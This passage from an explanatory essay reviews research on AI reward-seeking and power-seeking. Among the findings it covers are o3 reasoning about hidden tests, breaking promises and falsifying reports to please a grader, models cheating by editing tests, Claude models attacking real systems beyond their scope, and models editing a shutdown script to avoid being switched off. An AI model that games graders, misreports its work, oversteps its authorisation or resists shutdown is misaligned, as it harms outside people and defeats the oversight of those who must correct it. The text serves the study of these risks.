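What agents pursue is easier to study in language models, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's story. In one example, the model's reasoning includes the question of whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

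Such reasoning became more common as training went on, even where the model's reasoning got no longer overall. In tests of alignment, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had never trained on tests of that kind. Later stages of training, including safety training, changed the rate of metagaming in very different ways:

| Test | Metagaming after capabilities training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
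|---|---|---|
| an impossible coding task that the model could falsely report as done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| a quiz on which a high score would block the model's deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| a log that the model could falsify to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the last test, the rate of misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, though the two figures come from different models and are not comparable.

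A model can mention a grader without acting on its beliefs about what the grader wants. Testing whether it acts on those beliefs requires changing them and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in o3 and two other models. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

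In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference. This failed because a model that learned the grader liked a certain coding style might infer that users liked it too, and adopt it to please them. So the researchers gave the grader and another party opposite preferences, then trained a second copy of the model with the preferences reversed. If both copies follow the grader's preference, a wish to please the other party can't explain their behaviour.

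One test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Each figure comes from about 300 runs:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
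|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, so a developer who tested this copy could easily have mistaken it for an honest model. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

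Højmark and colleagues also tested choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly favored the grader's preference during training, whether it conflicted with the preferences of users, those of OpenAI's leadership or the requirements of a fictional EU law. The model's choices changed comparatively little when two of those other three conflicted with each other. A general increase in the model's readiness to act on what it had read would not explain this difference.

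They then applied the method to models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. When the models chose between two ways of building a list, learning to cheat had raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than the cheats themselves.

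The evidence is limited because the rise over training comes from a single run of one model without safety training, and most tasks were short. The researchers adjusted their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

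These results also don't refute Turner's narrower claim. A model that writes what it thinks a grader wants would not necessarily choose reward over finishing a task. In the promise test, the copy that believed the grader rewards finished tasks could please it by finishing the task. The other copy usually left the task unfinished, which looks more like putting reward first, but Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also pushed both copies towards general honesty. They deliberately leave open whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. But their results count against a simple version of the view that reward only builds habits, because the late version of o3 changed what it did when its beliefs about the grader changed, which a fixed habit would not do.

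Models also act from habit, and people disagree about how much of their everyday behaviour this explains. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". An example of a reflex is a verbal tic that a model can't stop using, even when it can explain exactly why the user dislikes it. A model flexibly pursuing a high grade tries another exploit when one fails. nostalgebraist thinks that current models pursue grades flexibly when a task looks graded, but that nearly all the bad behaviour people meet in ordinary use is reflex. In the comments, Schoen objected that this gives too much weight to one person's experience, and that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding.

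A model that tracks its grader differs from the CoinRun agent, whose habit didn't change when the coin moved, and from the agents of Krakovna and Kramar, whose goals in new situations are random. It might shut down readily if it believed that a grader was checking for obedience, and resist if it believed that only finished tasks counted. Changing the model's belief about its grader, as in the experiment on promises, resembles the swaps in the retargetability theorem. But the theorem predicts a tendency only when one side has more options than the other, and here each side had just one, keeping the promise or breaking it. To predict how such a model would respond to a real shutdown request, we would need to know whether it thinks there is a grader at that moment and, if so, what it believes the grader rewards.

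## How far current AI agents are from optimal

For most tasks, nobody knows how well the best possible policy would do, so we can't directly measure how far an agent falls short of it. The board game Go is a partial exception, because a perfect player who alternated colours would win at least half its games against any opponent. One player usually starts with a few extra points, including a half point that rules out ties, so one colour must win if both sides play perfectly, though nobody knows which.

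### Go programs that amateurs can beat

Go programs have been stronger than the best human players since about 2017. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a program solely to beat one of them, KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, whereas a perfect player in KataGo's place would have won at least half.

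Human amateurs easily beat the attacking program, but it can still defeat KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large circular group of stones, then surrounds the group, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it to beat a top program in 14 games out of 15.

KataGo's record against ordinary opponents didn't reveal this, because they almost never create such positions. Similarly, in the corridor, a policy that was wrong only in the top cell got a perfect score as long as every episode started in the middle.

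In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to fix the problem: training programs on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, training them through repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program. So even in a game with fixed rules, full observability and unlimited practice, training produced agents that were far better than people but still a long way from optimal.

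### Uneven competence

Agents based on language models have no equivalent of perfect play to measure against, but their success rates give some indication of how far they are from optimal. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 the agents the company uses for AI research completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. But Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

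A single $\varepsilon$ would hide this difference, which matters most for plans with many steps. If a plan required five tasks to succeed in a row without retries, an agent with a 79% success rate per task would complete it 31% of the time. At 25% per task, the agent would complete it about once in a thousand attempts. Real agents can often try again, so these figures are too pessimistic for work where a failed attempt does little harm. They are more relevant to an agent that tries to evade its overseers, since it might not get a second attempt.

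METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

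### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different problem from one that makes unpredictable mistakes, but both can have the same failure rate. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is unpredictable.

They split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

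Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For coding tasks, they recorded which of a task's unit tests each attempt passed, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and took the mean squared difference from a perfect row of 1s. Suppose a task has two tests:

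| Agent | Chance of passing test 1 | Chance of passing test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Mostly right | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The consistent agent and the erratic one pass the same number of tests on average. If we run the erratic agent again after it fails a test, it has a 50% chance of passing, while the consistent agent will fail test 2 however often we run it. In general, error-incoherence on this measure is the chance that an agent that failed a test would pass it on another attempt.

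The agent in the last row is mostly right and the most reliable of the three, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its few mistakes are nearly all accidents. An agent's error-incoherence can therefore rise without the agent becoming more erratic overall.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of Chinese models of different sizes. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would agree to be disconnected. In most experiments, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, and got similar results with other versions.

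The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of models' error on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate.

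This doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent, because a model that gets confused partway through may reason for longer as a result. When Hägele and colleagues told models to use more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning caused inconsistency, we would expect error-incoherence to have risen.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. The paper describes larger models as "often" more incoherent in one place and "sometimes" more incoherent in another. The Qwen3 results seem to support only "sometimes".

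Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from an artificial task. They trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, they got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it without drifting.

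Averaging several attempts removes some of the variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias didn't change. Averaging four attempts by the erratic agent in the table would reduce its variance from 0.25 to about 0.06 but leave its squared bias at 0.25. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is rarely practical for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't undo an action such as deleting a file and try again.

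### What inconsistency means for power-seeking

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, advanced AI is less likely to gather power methodically, though accidents can also do a great deal of harm.

One reason to be careful with this conclusion is that, as Hägele and colleagues say, their tasks had well-specified targets. A model trained on a reward that differs from what its developers want may make consistent errors because of that reward. Hägele and colleagues worry that these errors would come to dominate as models improve and other kinds of error shrink.

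Bias and variance also don't measure whether an agent has a goal. A model that always fails a test because it doesn't know how a certain library works has high bias but isn't pursuing anything. And an agent can make unpredictable final choices while reliably staying switched on. If the Pac-Man player that picks an outcome at random had a hundred kinds of fruit to choose from, it would almost always survive, even though its choice of fruit would be highly inconsistent.

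The study's models are also several generations old, since Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini all came out in 2025. The measurements may still describe how those models failed, but they don't show how much of a late-2026 model's error is variance.

### Choosing what to find out

Under partial observability, an agent also has to decide when to gather information. The simplest test is a bandit problem. In the version used here, each of several buttons gives a reward with its own unknown probability.

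In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with no further training. Most combinations of model and prompt explored poorly. A common failure was to stop trying the best button early on and never return to it. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt told it to reason step by step and the researchers' program summarised its past results. In a larger problem, writing a good summary might be as hard as making the decision.

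*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measures separately whether a model knows what to do and whether it does it. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models to calculate a score for each button, with a bonus for buttons they had rarely tried, and then press the button with the highest score. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But even when it was correct, they pressed the button that had given the best rewards so far 58% of the time and the one with the highest score only 21% of the time. Further training by reinforcement learning made them explore more and lose less reward.

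Both studies used models that are now well behind the frontier, and bandit problems are much simpler than research or software work, so we shouldn't infer from these studies that current agents would fail in the same way. But METR's finding that Mythos 5 prioritized the wrong information suggests that choosing what to look at was still a weakness in mid-2026, at least on an open-ended task.

The gap between reasoning and choice also matters for the theory. An agent might write down a good argument for staying switched on and still not act on it, just as the Gemma models often didn't follow their own calculations. It might also reason correctly that it ought to stop and then carry on.

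### Acting on mistaken beliefs

Several Claude models carried on when they should have stopped. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access and were working in a simulation, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

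In POMDP terms, the models had good reason for their initial belief about the hidden state, then received evidence against it. Suppose an agent starts out 95% sure that it is in a simulation, then makes two independent observations, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to about 16%. An agent that still thought it was probably in a simulation would be greatly underweighting the evidence.

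Anthropic found that one internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the same evidence, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue with the task.

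A mistaken belief doesn't explain everything Mythos 5 did. Anthropic edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, then reran the model from that point. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as recklessness. Even a modest chance that the systems were real should have made stopping more attractive to an agent that cared about harm to outsiders.

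Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, realised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the exercise allowed the attack. It proceeded much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

Chance also played a large part. The internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases. Results varied similarly in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the internet connection was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. A tester who watched only one run would have had a 79% chance of seeing no such actions.

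People have disagreed about how to describe the incidents. In July, Anthropic called them closer to operational failures, and it later admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company had also told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. Both explanations are partly right, since the incidents wouldn't have happened without the faulty setup, but a model that weighed the evidence properly would have stopped.

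The incidents are mixed evidence about power-seeking. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence and no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. The exercise was to break into a system, so the models' efforts to gain access show little about what they would do with other goals. But the models also pursued a single task for many hours and got around obstacles. Their answers to the same question might vary a lot between attempts, as Hägele and colleagues found with earlier models, but within one attempt they could be very persistent. An agent can do serious damage in pursuit of a goal without being optimal, or even right about where it is.

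In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

### Tests of shutdown avoidance

Unlike the incidents, a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit, directly tested whether models would resist shutdown. The models had to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could find and edit the program that would carry out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still prevented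 the shutdown in 7 of 100.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation for why the model resisted shutdown. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, but not which instruction mattered more. When they added that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the models they tested, including o3, stopped resisting.

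*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes Palisade's much larger follow-up tests, which covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. The results depended heavily on the wording and position of the instruction, which supports the view that ambiguity matters. But even when explicitly told not to interfere with shutdown, the most resistant model interfered in up to 97% of runs. Ambiguity therefore explains o3's behaviour well but doesn't seem to explain every model's.

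Neither side of this dispute has tested the power-seeking theorems. The theorems concern what happens across many goals, while every run here gave the model the same kind of goal, a task it could finish only by staying on. Almost any agent trying to finish such a task has a reason to prevent the shutdown. A closer test would give a model many goals, including some it could achieve just as well by shutting down, and count how often it resisted. If it resisted even after finishing its work, an unfinished task could not explain the resistance.

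The tests show that a model needs no special skill to avoid a shutdown if the off switch is a file it can edit, but not how it would behave if the switch were harder to reach or if it didn't suspect it was being tested. The exact rates apply only to 2025 models and particular prompts. Adding one sentence could reduce the rate for o3 to zero, so we can't treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

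### Risk that is low because ability is limited

If current agents do sometimes resist shutdown or ignore evidence, one reason they haven't done far more harm may be that they aren't yet capable enough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

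Their review was fairly brief. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Both facts make the agreement weaker evidence. The criticism seems less affected, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to want it published.

An argument from limited ability gets weaker as models improve. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons were growing about sixfold over nine months, or doubling every three and a half months. If current models were safe only because they couldn't do tasks ten times as long as those they can do now, that margin would last just under a year at the same rate.

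This calculation is only an illustration. Nobody knows how long a task an agent would have to complete before it could permanently escape control, and a main author of METR's original time-horizon study warned in January that people overstate the precision of the measurements. A time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work independently. A 50% success rate may be far too low for a plan that must not fail, or more than enough if failed attempts go unnoticed.

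The margin already shows signs of shrinking. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that its best tests of automated research had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models' capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they get larger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

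Greater ability could also remove some of the errors that make current agents dangerous. A model that weighed evidence better would be less likely to mistake the real internet for a simulation, and Anthropic's newer models reasoned with less bias in the company's tests. But a model that can identify its environment accurately can also detect more reliably when nobody is checking its work. Better judgement would prevent accidents like those of 2026 only if the model's goals also included avoiding them.
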